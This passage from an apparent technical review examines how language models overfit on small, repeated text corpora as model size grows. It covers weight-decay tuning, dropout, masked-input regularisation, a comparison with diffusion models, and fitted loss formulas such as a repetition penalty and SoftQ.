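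The shape of the 1.4B model still complicates the diagnosis, because it has only 16 layers while the 600M model has 24. The ratio of width to number of layers is 85, 64, 43 and 128 from the smallest model to the largest, so the two models whose order matters most also differ most in shape. A wide, shallow model might predict new text slightly worse than a deeper one of the same size, even if its training loss is low.

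Kim and colleagues do not think the shape is a severe problem, because the same 1.4B model beat the 600M one once they had tuned weight decay for each size. The shape may still have raised the 1.4B model's loss, however. By their fitted curve, tuning lowered that loss by about 0.3 nats, enough to hide a 0.02-nat penalty from the shape.

Xu and colleagues' models all have the same proportions, which allows a partial comparison with Kim and colleagues' models. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and 100M tokens, the loss fell from 3.95 at 140M parameters to 3.88 at 257M and 3.82 at 664M. The loss was still falling at 664M parameters, or 6.6 per unique token, which is close to the 7 in Kim and colleagues' 1.4B model. This does not prove that shape caused the rise, because Xu and colleagues also used 10% dropout and a lower learning rate. A direct test would be to train a 1.4B model with 24 or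 more layers, using Kim and colleagues' standard recipe and several seeds.

### Rises that come from the comparison

Some rises have causes unrelated to how well the larger model trained. The easiest cause to rule out is a fixed-compute curve presented as a fixed-data curve. If N × D is the same for every run, the curve is fixed-compute.

Claims that larger models suffer more from repetition need a similar check, because the trend depends on what the researchers held constant. Chai and Xiong tested this in three ways:

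- With 1B unique tokens for every size, the best number of epochs fell as the models grew.
- With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, it stayed at about four on web text from 23M to 1.2B parameters.
- With 20 total tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset repeated eight times, repetition raised the loss less in larger models. The increase was a third smaller at 1.2B than at 45M on web text, and a fifth smaller on code.

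Someone with a fixed corpus is in the first situation, and results from the other two do not apply directly.

Counting embeddings in model size can distort the size axis. The layer dimensions that Kim and colleagues list imply about 23M non-embedding weights in their 150M model and about 900M in their 1.4B model, so the rest of the network grows about fortyfold while the stated size grows ninefold. Counting embeddings changes where a minimum appears on the axis, but not which model has the lower loss. It can also change the order of sizes if the vocabularies differ, since a model may have more parameters only because its embedding table is larger.

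Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count can also create an apparent effect of size. Chai and Xiong compared the damage from repeated data across models with the same number of repetitions and the same ratio of parameters to unique tokens. The damage still seemed to depend on model size when they excluded embeddings from the count, but that dependence almost disappeared when they included them.

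Comparing final losses can also lead to a different conclusion from comparing minimum losses. Bryant and Liu used the minimum because a developer would normally deploy the best checkpoint. But the best checkpoint of a long run may come before the learning rate has fallen, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

This may have happened in Xu and colleagues' diffusion language models. With ordinary weight decay, the lowest loss was 3.60 for the 257M model and 3.68 for the 664M model, which looks like a clear rise even with early stopping. Both models had a 500-epoch learning rate schedule. The smaller model reached its lowest loss at epoch 483, when the learning rate was almost at its floor, while the larger model reached its lowest loss at epoch 141, when the rate was still more than 80% of its peak. A separate run of the larger model with a full schedule of about 141 epochs might have lowered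 its loss considerably, so the difference of 0.08 is weak evidence about size until someone does that run.

The choice of validation text also matters. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined models that other researchers had trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. They compared the models' scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, at equal validation loss. The RedPajama models looked better when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was code in 100 programming languages.

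That reversal was between training corpora, so it does not show that the choice of validation text can reverse the order of model sizes. But this could plausibly happen with repeated data, because repetition raises the loss on some kinds of text more than others. Chai and Xiong trained a 59M model separately on each of seven sources. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen.

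Suppose a larger model's validation loss is 0.10 higher than a smaller model's on code and 0.02 lower on prose. Its average loss is higher if code makes up more than a sixth of the validation text, and lower if code makes up less. Reporting the loss for each source separately would show both differences. The average is still useful for choosing a model if the validation text has the same mix as the text the model will have to predict.

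A real rise in validation loss also doesn't always mean worse performance on tasks. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of epochs, benchmark scores began to get worse only at about twice as many epochs as it took for validation loss to start rising. Someone who cares mainly about a particular task should therefore measure performance on that task at several model sizes, and estimate the seed noise in those scores separately.

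## Adjusting regularisation to model size

If training loss falls while validation loss rises as models grow, stronger regularisation may help the larger ones. Many developers set weight decay to 0.1 at every size, a default that Kim and colleagues trace to GPT-3. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each size, the best value was up to 32 times higher, and validation loss in their sweep no longer rose with model size.

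### What weight decay does to a weight

Kim and colleagues used an optimiser called AdamW. At each step, it changes every weight w as follows:

w ← w − ηu − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The gradient gives the direction of change in the weight w that would raise the training loss, and u is the gradient's recent average divided by its typical size. Subtracting ηu therefore makes the model fit the training text more closely, and subtracting ηλw shrinks the weight by a fraction ηλ.

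If u stays constant, the two terms balance at w = −u/λ. With u = −0.01, the weight settles at 0.1 if λ is 0.1, and at about 0.003 if λ is 3.2.

The speed of the shrinkage depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, as a weight with a gradient of zero shows. In Kim and colleagues' runs on 200M tokens, an epoch has about 800 updates, and the learning rate averages half its peak over a run. Using their best settings at a weight decay of 0.1, such a weight shrinks by these amounts over a whole run:

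| Parameters | Peak learning rate | Epochs | Total shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.003 | 8 | about 60% |
| 300M | 0.001 | 8 | about 25% |
| 600M | 0.001 | 4 | about 15% |
| 1.4B | 0.0003 | 4 | about 5% |

The same weight decay has less effect on a larger model because the larger model trains with a lower learning rate and for fewer epochs. At 1.4B parameters, training ends before weight decay has much effect. With the tuned settings described below, the shrinkage from weight decay exceeds 99.9% at every size.

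A rough calculation suggests why strong weight decay mainly affects memorised details. If one passage changes a weight in the 1.4B model, and no other passage affects that weight until the first is repeated an epoch later, about 98% of the change remains with the standard settings and less than 10% with the tuned ones, assuming the peak learning rate. A pattern that occurs in every batch does not fade like this, because each update reinforces it. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because many passages affect each weight at once.

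Strong weight decay hurts performance when text does not repeat. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to single-epoch runs, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 raised the fitted loss floor E by about 0.2 nats. In their multi-epoch runs, the stronger setting reduced overfitting. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues trained 300M-parameter models on a mixture of the original corpus and a larger amount of text generated by other models, the best weight decay was 0.1 again, even though the original corpus still repeated 16 times.

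### Kim and colleagues' tuned sweep

The search for the best settings was the same as in their standard sweep, with weight decay as a third setting alongside learning rate and epochs. For each model size and corpus, it went as follows:

1. Start from a few runs near the expected best settings.
2. Take the run with the lowest validation loss and try its neighbours. Each neighbour moves one setting up or down by one step, so three settings give six neighbours.
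3. If a neighbour has a lower loss, repeat step 2 from there.
4. Stop when no neighbour is better.

Each step doubled or halved the weight decay, and the steps for the other two settings were the same as before. The maximum values were 6.4 for weight decay, 64 for epochs and 0.003 for learning rate. With four learning rates, seven epoch counts and eight weight decays, a full grid would take 224 runs per model size. A search that starts four steps from its final settings takes at most 27 runs.

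This method can miss an improvement that requires changing two settings together, such as a higher weight decay with a lower learning rate. Kim and colleagues saw no such case in their early experiments. On 200M tokens, the search chose these settings:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay | Loss from the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 3.78 |
| 300M | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 3.60 |
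| 600M | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.51 |
| 1.4B | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 3.47 |

Every size could now train for twice as many epochs as in the standard sweep, and the 300M and 1.4B models could use learning rates about three times higher. The measured loss fell at every step in size. The last column comes from the law that Kim and colleagues fitted to the four losses, with N in billions:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

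The published constants are rounded, so the column may be off by a few hundredths at the smallest size. The asymptote of 3.43 is 0.32 nats below 3.75, their estimate of the best loss the standard recipe can reach at any size. Larger models account for most of this gain: tuning lowered the loss by about 0.3 nats at 1.4B parameters, but by at most about 0.1 at 150M. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much unique text to match the tuned 1.4B model.

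An exponent close to 1 means that each doubling of N removes about half of the remaining gap to the asymptote. In the C4 fit of the Chinchilla law, with an exponent of 0.353, a doubling removes only 22%. The tuned curve therefore falls quickly and then flattens. Going from 150M to 300M parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 0.17 nats, while going beyond 1.4B, no matter how far, lowers it by less than 0.04.

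Scores on three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge show the same contrast. Kim and colleagues ran these tests only after choosing their recipes by validation loss. The scores below are average percentages, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

| Recipe | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, weight decay 0.1 | 54.4 | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| Tuned weight decay | 55.1 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

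With the standard recipe, a model nine times larger scored no better. With tuned weight decay, it gained more than five points.

### Reusing settings across sizes

Tuning only the smallest model and reusing its settings takes fewer runs than a search at every size, but it can produce a misleading curve of loss against model size. Kim and colleagues tested this with settings from their 150M model. When they kept its weight decay of 0.8 at every size and retuned the learning rate and epochs, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew, even though this weight decay is eight times the usual strength. When they instead kept its 16 epochs and retuned the learning rate and weight decay, the curve levelled off much earlier than with full tuning.

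When the corpus and the model grew in proportion, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs near 16. On 200M tokens, these settings were best only for the 150M model, so the pattern applies at about 0.75 parameters per unique token. For a 600M model and 800M tokens, a weight decay of 0.8 and 16 epochs would be sensible starting points for a search.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different recipe, which included 10% dropout and another learning-rate schedule. The table shows the best weight decay for each model size and number of unique tokens:

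| Parameters | 100M tokens | 200M tokens | 300M tokens | 400M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 140M | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 257M | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664M | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The best weight decay rises down each column and falls along each row, apart from a few ties. The three combinations with about 0.7 parameters per token (72M with 100M tokens, 140M with 200M, and 257M with 400M) all did best with a weight decay of 0.4 and 32 epochs. Kim and colleagues' best values at a similar ratio were 0.8 and 16 epochs, so the pattern holds in both studies but the numbers depend on the rest of the training recipe. The usual weight decay of 0.1 was best only for the smallest model on the two largest corpora, where there were at least four unique tokens per parameter.

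Much of the increase in weight decay makes up for lower learning rates. When Xu and colleagues went from 72M to 1.4B parameters on 100M tokens, the best weight decay rose eightfold and the best learning rate fell tenfold. The product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, which sets how much each update shrinks the weights, was therefore slightly lower in the larger model. In Kim and colleagues' sweep, ηλ was only a third higher at 1.4B than at 150M. Lowering the learning rate for a larger model without raising the weight decay therefore also weakens the regularisation.

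### Dropout

Dropout, which sets some internal values to zero at random only during training, also limits memorisation. If the network stores a detail in a way that needs five particular values to be active, 10% dropout leaves all five active only 59% of the time, so the network cannot rely on that combination.

Xue and colleagues found that dropout recovered part of the accuracy lost to repeated text, but that it needed careful tuning in larger models. There is less evidence on how to adjust dropout for model size than on how to adjust weight decay. Kim and colleagues did not use dropout, though they expected it to help, and Xu and colleagues set it to 10% at every size. With tuned weight decay, validation loss fell as models grew in both studies, and Kim and colleagues' result shows that dropout is not essential for this.

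Dropout may still delay a rise in validation loss when weight decay is too weak. This may be one reason why Xu and colleagues' loss kept falling at a weight decay of 0.1 while Kim and colleagues' did not, though the two recipes also differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that Gao and colleagues lowered validation loss in a 0.6B model by using a weight decay of 0.5 with 10% dropout in part of the network. That test changed weight decay and dropout together, so it does not isolate the effect of dropout either.

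### Masked-input regularisation

Another way to discourage memorisation is to hide part of the context. Xu and colleagues call their version masked-input regularisation. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary next-token loss on a batch of text.
2. For each passage, draw a masking rate r at random between 0 and 0.5.
3. Make a copy in which each token has probability r of being replaced by a mask symbol.
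4. Compute the next-token loss with the masked copy as input.
5. Add 0.4 times this loss to the ordinary one, and update the weights.

In the invented sentence about the library on Kestrel Street, a network can recall the year 1937 from the street name. If "Kestrel" and "Street" are single tokens, both remain visible in about 58% of masked copies. In the rest, the network has to rely more on general patterns, such as where years tend to occur. The method roughly doubles the compute per training step, but the finished model runs normally, without masks.

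Xu and colleagues added masking to models whose weight decay was already tuned. The table gives results for one seed on 100M tokens of web text, and the reduction in loss on 100M tokens of code.

| Parameters | Web text, no masking | Web text, with masking | Reduction, web text | Reduction, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72M | 3.616 | 3.614 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 140M | 3.471 | 3.468 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
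| 257M | 3.422 | 3.405 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 664M | 3.367 | 3.333 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| 1.4B | 3.340 | 3.308 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

On web text, masking lowered the loss for all five seeds at every model size. The average reduction grew from about 0.006 nats at 72M parameters to about 0.03 in the two largest models. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their theory that larger models benefit more from masking because they memorise more. The code results do not show this trend. With masking, the loss on code rose slightly, from 0.985 at 257M parameters to 0.988 at 664M, although the settings came from web text and the rise is small enough to be chance.

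The 1.4B model's gain may come partly from extra training. Without masking, its best epoch count was 16, the highest value tried, and masking adds a second pass over each passage. But the 664M model gained just as much, and its best epoch count was not at the edge of the range tried, so extra passes probably don't explain the whole gain.

The effect on downstream tasks is less clear. Masking raised the 1.4B model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%. Random guessing gets 50%, so the model was below chance without masking and only slightly above it with masking. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the score rose by 2.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

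### The comparison with diffusion models

Diffusion language models also train on text with randomly hidden tokens. Ni and colleagues report that, when text does not repeat, these models need two to five times as much data as ordinary language models for the same compute. But they also cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which diffusion models consistently did better when text was scarce and repeated many times. They suggest this is because diffusion models learn to predict tokens in any order, use more compute per parameter and see a differently masked version of the text on each pass.

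According to Xu and colleagues, the earlier comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. They repeated the comparison on 100M tokens of web text with weak and strong weight decay:

| Model | Weight decay | 140M | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion | 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary | 0.8 or 1.6, tuned | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
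| Diffusion | 0.8 or 1.6, copied from the ordinary model | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At 257M parameters and a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model's validation loss was 0.28 nats lower than the ordinary model's. With strong regularisation, the ordinary model's loss was 0.06 nats lower than the diffusion model's. Most of the earlier advantage therefore came from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised ordinary ones.

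The figures do not show which kind of model is better when both have strong regularisation. The table gives an upper bound on each diffusion model's loss, so the true loss may be lower. The diffusion models also had no tuning beyond the weight decay copied from the ordinary models. But they used far more compute. At 257M parameters, the diffusion model trained for 500 epochs and the strongly regularised ordinary model for 16.

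Part of the ordinary model's improvement may come from other settings, since the weakly regularised version had a fixed peak learning rate of 0.0002, while the strongly regularised one used 0.001 and twice as many epochs. The diffusion runs are a cleaner test because only the weight decay changed. This change lowered the loss by 0.07 nats at 140M parameters, 0.12 at 257M and 0.29 at 664M, and the loss no longer rose between 257M and 664M. Part of the gain at 664M may come from the learning-rate schedule, since the weakly regularised model had its best checkpoint early in a long run.

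### Evidence that tuning restores a falling curve

A law with three constants will usually fit four points closely, so the good fit in Kim and colleagues' sweep is weak evidence for the law by itself. They repeated the fit with three sets of seeds and got asymptotes within 0.02 nats of each other, but they still advise treating the asymptotes as rough estimates.

In a later version of the paper, Kim and colleagues tested the law on two new models with 1.5B and 3.2B parameters. Both had the same ratio of width to layers as the 600M model, which avoids the odd shape of the original 1.4B model. Large enough models still overfitted with standard regularisation, so that shape is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise in the standard sweep.

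Tuning regularisation for both new models gave the same best settings as at 600M and 1.4B, including a weight decay of 3.2. The law's predictions of their losses were off by 0.005 and 0.008 nats. This is good evidence that the loss does not turn sharply upward by 3.2B parameters, or 16 per unique token, but weaker evidence that it is still falling there. The law predicts a drop of only about 0.018 nats between 1.5B and 3.2B, so with those errors the measured drop was between about 0.005 and 0.03. Given the seed noise measured at 300M, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the curve could already be flat.

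Kim and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model that used about 300M parameters per token but had four times as many weights in its feed-forward layers as their ordinary 300M model. Xue and colleagues found that such models overfit more under a fixed recipe. After tuning, the mixture-of-experts model had a loss of 3.577 and the ordinary model 3.587. Changing the random seed shifts the loss by about as much, so the extra weights did no visible harm.

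Loss fell as models grew in Xu and colleagues' tuned runs, but this is only partly independent support because they took their web text from Kim and colleagues' corpus. They also trained on code, using the settings they had tuned on web text. In those runs too, the loss without masking fell with each increase in model size, from 1.064 at 72M parameters to 0.983 at 1.4B.

NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest run by qlabs (2026), is a further test with another corpus and optimiser. Entrants train on 100M tokens of web text and compete for the lowest validation loss. While preparing the first baseline, the organisers found that, without suitable regularisation, a 1.4B model beat a 2.7B one. With heavy weight decay, larger models did better, and dropout lowered the loss further. The baseline they published in February 2026 has 2.7B parameters, a weight decay of 1.6, 10% dropout and a validation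 loss of 3.402. It has 27 parameters per unique token, but more than half are in the embeddings.

The next entry lowered the loss to 3.376 by reshuffling the text before every epoch. Kim and colleagues had kept the same order throughout and suspected that this raised their losses. The reduction of 0.026 is larger than the one predicted from doubling their 1.4B model, so at that size, other training choices can matter more than adding parameters. Ensembling can also help. qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) later reported that an ensemble trained on 100M tokens matched a standard model trained on 1B tokens.

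All these corpora are small. The largest that Kim and colleagues used has 1.6B tokens, and their largest model for it had fewer parameters than tokens, so that part of the sweep hardly tests models with many more parameters than tokens. The ridge regression theorem does not settle what happens at larger sizes either, because it guarantees a falling loss curve only under its own assumptions.

Strong weight decay may also be the wrong choice for a model already trained on other data. When Kim and colleagues continued training a 3B Llama model on 4B tokens of mathematical text, smaller batches and repeated epochs improved its average score, but higher weight decay did not help. This may be because weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, including those that hold what the model learned in its original training.

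## Loss formulas that allow for a rise, and how to fit them

The Chinchilla law predicts that a larger model always does better on a fixed corpus, so it cannot show where the loss starts to rise. Researchers have extended it to repeated data, producing some formulas in which the loss levels off as N grows and others in which it rises. Much of the difference comes from the runs used to fit the formulas, in particular whether the researchers kept one training recipe or retuned it for each model size.

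### Effective tokens and effective parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla law but replaced N and D with effective values, N′ and D′, which stop growing when there is too much repetition or too many parameters:

L = E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β

D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

N′ = N_opt × [1 + 5.3 × (1 − e^(−X/5.3))]

N_opt is the compute-optimal model size for one epoch over U tokens, and X = N/N_opt − 1 is the fraction by which the model's size N exceeds it. If a model is smaller than N_opt, all its parameters count.

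Under this formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.6. D′ never exceeds 16.4 times U, no matter how many epochs you train for. Similarly, a model with ten times N_opt parameters counts as one with 5.3 times N_opt, and no model counts as more than 6.3 times N_opt.

With the C4 constants, N_opt for 100M tokens is about 5M parameters, so N′ cannot exceed about 32M. The formula's lowest possible loss for this corpus is therefore about 3.87, slightly above the 3.72 that Muennighoff and colleagues measured in their best run. The predicted loss hardly changes past about 100M parameters.

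They also considered a variant in which the exponents α and β shrink as excess parameters and repetitions accumulate. The predicted loss can then rise, because a smaller α makes A/N^α larger. For a 1B model with A = 521, lowering α from 0.353 to 0.30 raises this term from 0.35 to 1.04 nats. They chose the saturating form instead.

The choice of runs also favoured a formula in which the loss levels off. Before fitting the constants 15.4 and 5.3, Muennighoff and colleagues removed runs in which extra parameters or epochs had raised the loss. The remaining 182 runs can show how quickly the benefit of a larger model fades, but they contain little information about when a larger model starts to raise the loss.

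When Lovelace and colleagues reanalysed these runs, they also found that the values used for E, A, B, α and β explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the 29 single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Those values came from Hoffmann and colleagues' C4 experiments, which used different software and text processing. Refitting them to the 29 runs raised the share explained to 99%.

With the refitted values, the parameter constant rose from 5.3 to 3,294. This makes N′ almost equal to N, so the formula no longer limits the benefit of extra parameters at any realistic size. Much of the apparent saturation had compensated for a poor base law, so the constant of 5.3 is weak evidence about how soon extra parameters stop helping.

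### Adding a penalty for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues began with 60 single-epoch runs on web text, using models of 15M to 1B parameters and 50M to 6B tokens. They fitted the Chinchilla law to these runs and used it to predict the loss of 81 multi-epoch runs, treating every repeated token as new. The residual, which is the measured loss minus the predicted loss, estimates how much worse repeated text is than the same amount of new text.

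For each combination of model size and corpus, the residual grew roughly as a power of R, with an exponent above 1. It was also larger for larger models and smaller corpora. The simplest formula with these features adds a single constant, P, to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

The data term still counts repeated tokens in full, so each epoch lowers that term and raises the penalty. A version with two added constants replaces N/U with (N/U)^κ, and a version with four uses the penalty P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ.

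At a weight decay of 0.1, the single-epoch fit gave E = 1.838, A = 216.6, α = 0.300, B = 4,964 and β = 0.427. The one-constant penalty has P = 0.0231. The four-constant penalty has P = 3.27 × 10^−7, δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.636. For a 250M model and 200M unique tokens, they give these values in nats:

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty, one constant | Penalty, four constants | Total loss, four constants |
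|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3.31 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

Between 8 and 16 epochs, the data term falls by 0.15 while the four-constant penalty rises by 0.35, so the loss goes up.

The next table shows how much of the variation in multi-epoch loss each formula explains (R²), on Lovelace and colleagues' own runs and on the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues. Lovelace and colleagues refitted every formula to each set. In the published set, they kept all runs of up to 64 epochs, including ones the original analysis had removed.

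| Formula | Own runs, weight decay 0.1 | Own runs, weight decay 1.0 | Published runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective tokens and parameters | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Penalty, one constant | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, two constants | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Penalty, four constants | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The one-constant penalty does much better than the saturating formula even though it has one fewer constant to describe repetition, so flexibility does not explain its advantage. At a weight decay of 1.0, the saturating formula is nearly as good because there is much less overfitting, which it does not capture.

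The formula fits both sets of runs well, but with different exponents. On Lovelace and colleagues' runs, the four-constant penalty grows faster than in proportion to N (κ = 1.35), and on the published runs it grows more slowly (κ = 0.80). The repetition exponent δ is 1.68 in one set and 1.04 in the other. Exponents fitted to one set are therefore poor predictions for the other.

Changing the training text had little effect on P, which was only 5% lower, at 0.0218, on a more heavily filtered web corpus. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071, and a weight decay of 3.0 lowered it to 0.0008. P can be compared in this way only with the one-constant penalty. In the four-constant version, the exponents change too, so P rises more than ten-thousandfold between weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0 even though overfitting falls.

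The penalty is zero when R = 0, so none of these versions can produce a rise within a single epoch. Lovelace and colleagues did not need a formula that could, since the Chinchilla law explained 99.8% of the variation in their single-epoch runs. They used batches of about 65,000 tokens, a quarter of the size Xu and colleagues used when they saw single-epoch loss rise. This fits the view that such rises come from too few updates.

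Ni and colleagues' law for diffusion models has a peak epoch instead of a separate penalty. The predicted loss falls with each pass over the data up to the peak and rises after it, and the peak comes earlier for larger models.

### Where the curve turns

With the one-constant penalty, only two terms depend on N. For a fixed corpus and number of epochs, the slope of the loss is

dL/dN = −αA/N^(1+α) + P × R/U

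The slope is negative when N is small, because another parameter then lowers the size term by more than it raises the penalty. Setting it to zero gives the size with the lowest loss:

N* = [αA × U/(P × R)]^(1/(1+α))

For 200M tokens and eight epochs at a weight decay of 0.1, αA is 65.0 and P × R is 0.161. The expression in brackets is then about 8.1 × 10^10, and raising it to the power 1/1.30 gives about 250M parameters. The table also shows the results for other epoch counts, the four-constant penalty and strong weight decay, all with 200M unique tokens.

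| Epochs | Weight decay 0.1, one constant | Weight decay 0.1, four constants | Weight decay 1.0, one constant | Weight decay 1.0, four constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 470M | 620M | 1.3B | 1.3B |
| 8 | 250M | 260M | 670M | 580M |
| 16 | 140M | 120M | 370M | 280M |

Lovelace and colleagues' multi-epoch runs stopped at 500M parameters, so the larger values are extrapolations. Even so, the best size clearly depends on the epoch count and weight decay as well as the corpus.

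Doubling the corpus multiplies N* by 2^(1/(1+α)), which is about 1.67 when α = 0.35. Making the corpus ten times larger multiplies N* by about 5.5, so the best number of parameters per token falls as the corpus grows. This assumes the same epoch count and recipe for both corpora.

Two sets of measurements allow a rough check. For the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, the refitted constants are α = 0.336, A = 433 and P = 0.0029. With these constants, the predicted N* on 100M tokens is about 360M parameters for 20 epochs and 150M for 60. The lowest measured losses were at 140M to 420M parameters over the same range of epochs. The agreement is encouraging, but many of those runs were used to fit the constants.

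Kim and colleagues' standard sweep on 200M tokens provides an independent check on the fit. Its best model had 600M parameters and trained for four epochs, close to the 470M and 620M in the table. But the formulas predict that, at four epochs, going from 600M to 1.4B parameters raises the loss by 0.11 to 0.16 nats, while Kim and colleagues measured a rise of about 0.02. They tuned the learning rate for each size, whereas Lovelace and colleagues used 0.0002 throughout, and the two recipes also differ in other ways.

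### Separate terms for capacity, training and overfitting

Bryant and Liu add up three sources of error and then limit how high the total can go:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The terms in h stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every outcome the same probability. As h grows, the fraction h/(1 + h) approaches 1 and the loss approaches L₀. When h is small, the fraction is close to h, so the formula resembles the Chinchilla law with an extra term.

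The limit also affects the predicted loss when losses are in the ordinary range. In the fit to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, E is 2.11 and L₀ is 10.8. With h = 0.2, the formula gives a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.86 if the three terms are added without the limit.

The overfitting term does not depend on the number of epochs, because Bryant and Liu designed the formula for the lowest validation loss during a run, which longer training cannot raise. Lovelace and colleagues needed a penalty that grows with R because they recorded the loss at the end of a run.

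With unlimited training, the b/D^β term disappears and the best size is

N* = [αa × U^δ/(γc)]^(1/(α+γ))

For Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the fitted constants give an N* of about 130M parameters for 100M tokens, and each doubling of the corpus multiplies N* by 1.65. The one-constant penalty gives almost the same growth, although the two formulas have quite different shapes. The growth rate is not the same for every kind of data; in the fit for the image dataset CIFAR-100, doubling the number of images triples N*.

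Bryant and Liu tested how well several formulas predict the losses of new runs, using four datasets from their own experiments and five published ones. For each dataset, they left out roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute, fitted the formulas to the rest and predicted the missing losses. They then repeated the test, this time leaving out the runs with the largest corpora. Their own formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests.

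On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the typical errors were:

| Formula | Error on runs with the most compute | Error on the largest corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| Effective tokens and parameters | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Bryant and Liu | 6.0% | 4.6% |

At a loss of 3.5, a 5% error is about 0.17 nats, much more than the difference in loss between neighbouring model sizes in most sweeps. The formula can therefore rank two similar sizes wrongly even if it is the best available for forecasting the loss of a large run.

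The remaining error may arise partly because the formula describes the lowest loss in a run, while the data are final losses, some after thousands of epochs. The formula cannot represent a rise in loss late in a run.

One of the two failures also involved repeated text. On the simple stories of TinyStories, the error for the runs with the most compute was 18%, compared with 8% for the effective-token formula. The overfitting term is still useful, because removing it raised the typical error on the runs used for fitting from 8% to 25% on TinyStories, and by much more on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

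By construction, the predicted loss on any finite dataset rises to L₀ as N goes to infinity. The formula therefore predicts that a large enough network will do no better than uniform guessing, even at its best checkpoint. No experiment has come near this limit, and the formula is better supported for model sizes around the minimum.

### Formulas for the best loss at each size

Xu and colleagues wanted a formula for the loss that remains after tuning epochs, learning rate and weight decay for every combination of model size and corpus. They call it SoftQ:

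L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

The formula does not include the number of epochs, because it has already been tuned. The only term containing N shrinks as N grows, so the predicted loss always falls too.

The formula comes from a theory in which a language model learns many separate skills, some needed much more often than others. A small model lacks the capacity for all of them, and a small corpus has too few examples of the rare ones. The constant ρ sets how sharply the loss changes from being limited by model size to being limited by corpus size.

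SoftQ and the Chinchilla law differ most in how they treat scarce data. Under the Chinchilla law, cutting a corpus from 400M to 100M tokens adds the same amount to the loss at every model size, whereas in Xu and colleagues' results the added loss grows with model size.

SoftQ can reproduce this because the two terms are added before the outer power applies. With N and U in billions, the fitted formula is

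L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

At 72M parameters, the size term is 319, and the data term is 460 for 100M tokens or 175 for 400M, so the larger corpus cuts their sum by about 37%. At 1.4B parameters the size term is only 29, so the same change in the data term cuts the sum by 58%. The larger model therefore gains proportionally more from the extra text, even though no term depends on both model size and corpus size.

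Xu and colleagues compared the formulas on their 20 tuned results and on Kim and colleagues' tuned results. They also fitted the formulas only to results from smaller corpora and compared them on the five results with 400M tokens. The table gives root-mean-square errors in nats.

| Formula | All 20 results | Predicting 400M tokens | Kim and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with U as the data | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
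| Effective tokens and parameters | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ's errors are about as large as the variation between random seeds that Kim and colleagues measured, so a better formula could hardly reduce them. The test on 400M tokens is modest because it extrapolates only from 300M tokens and uses model sizes already included in the fit.

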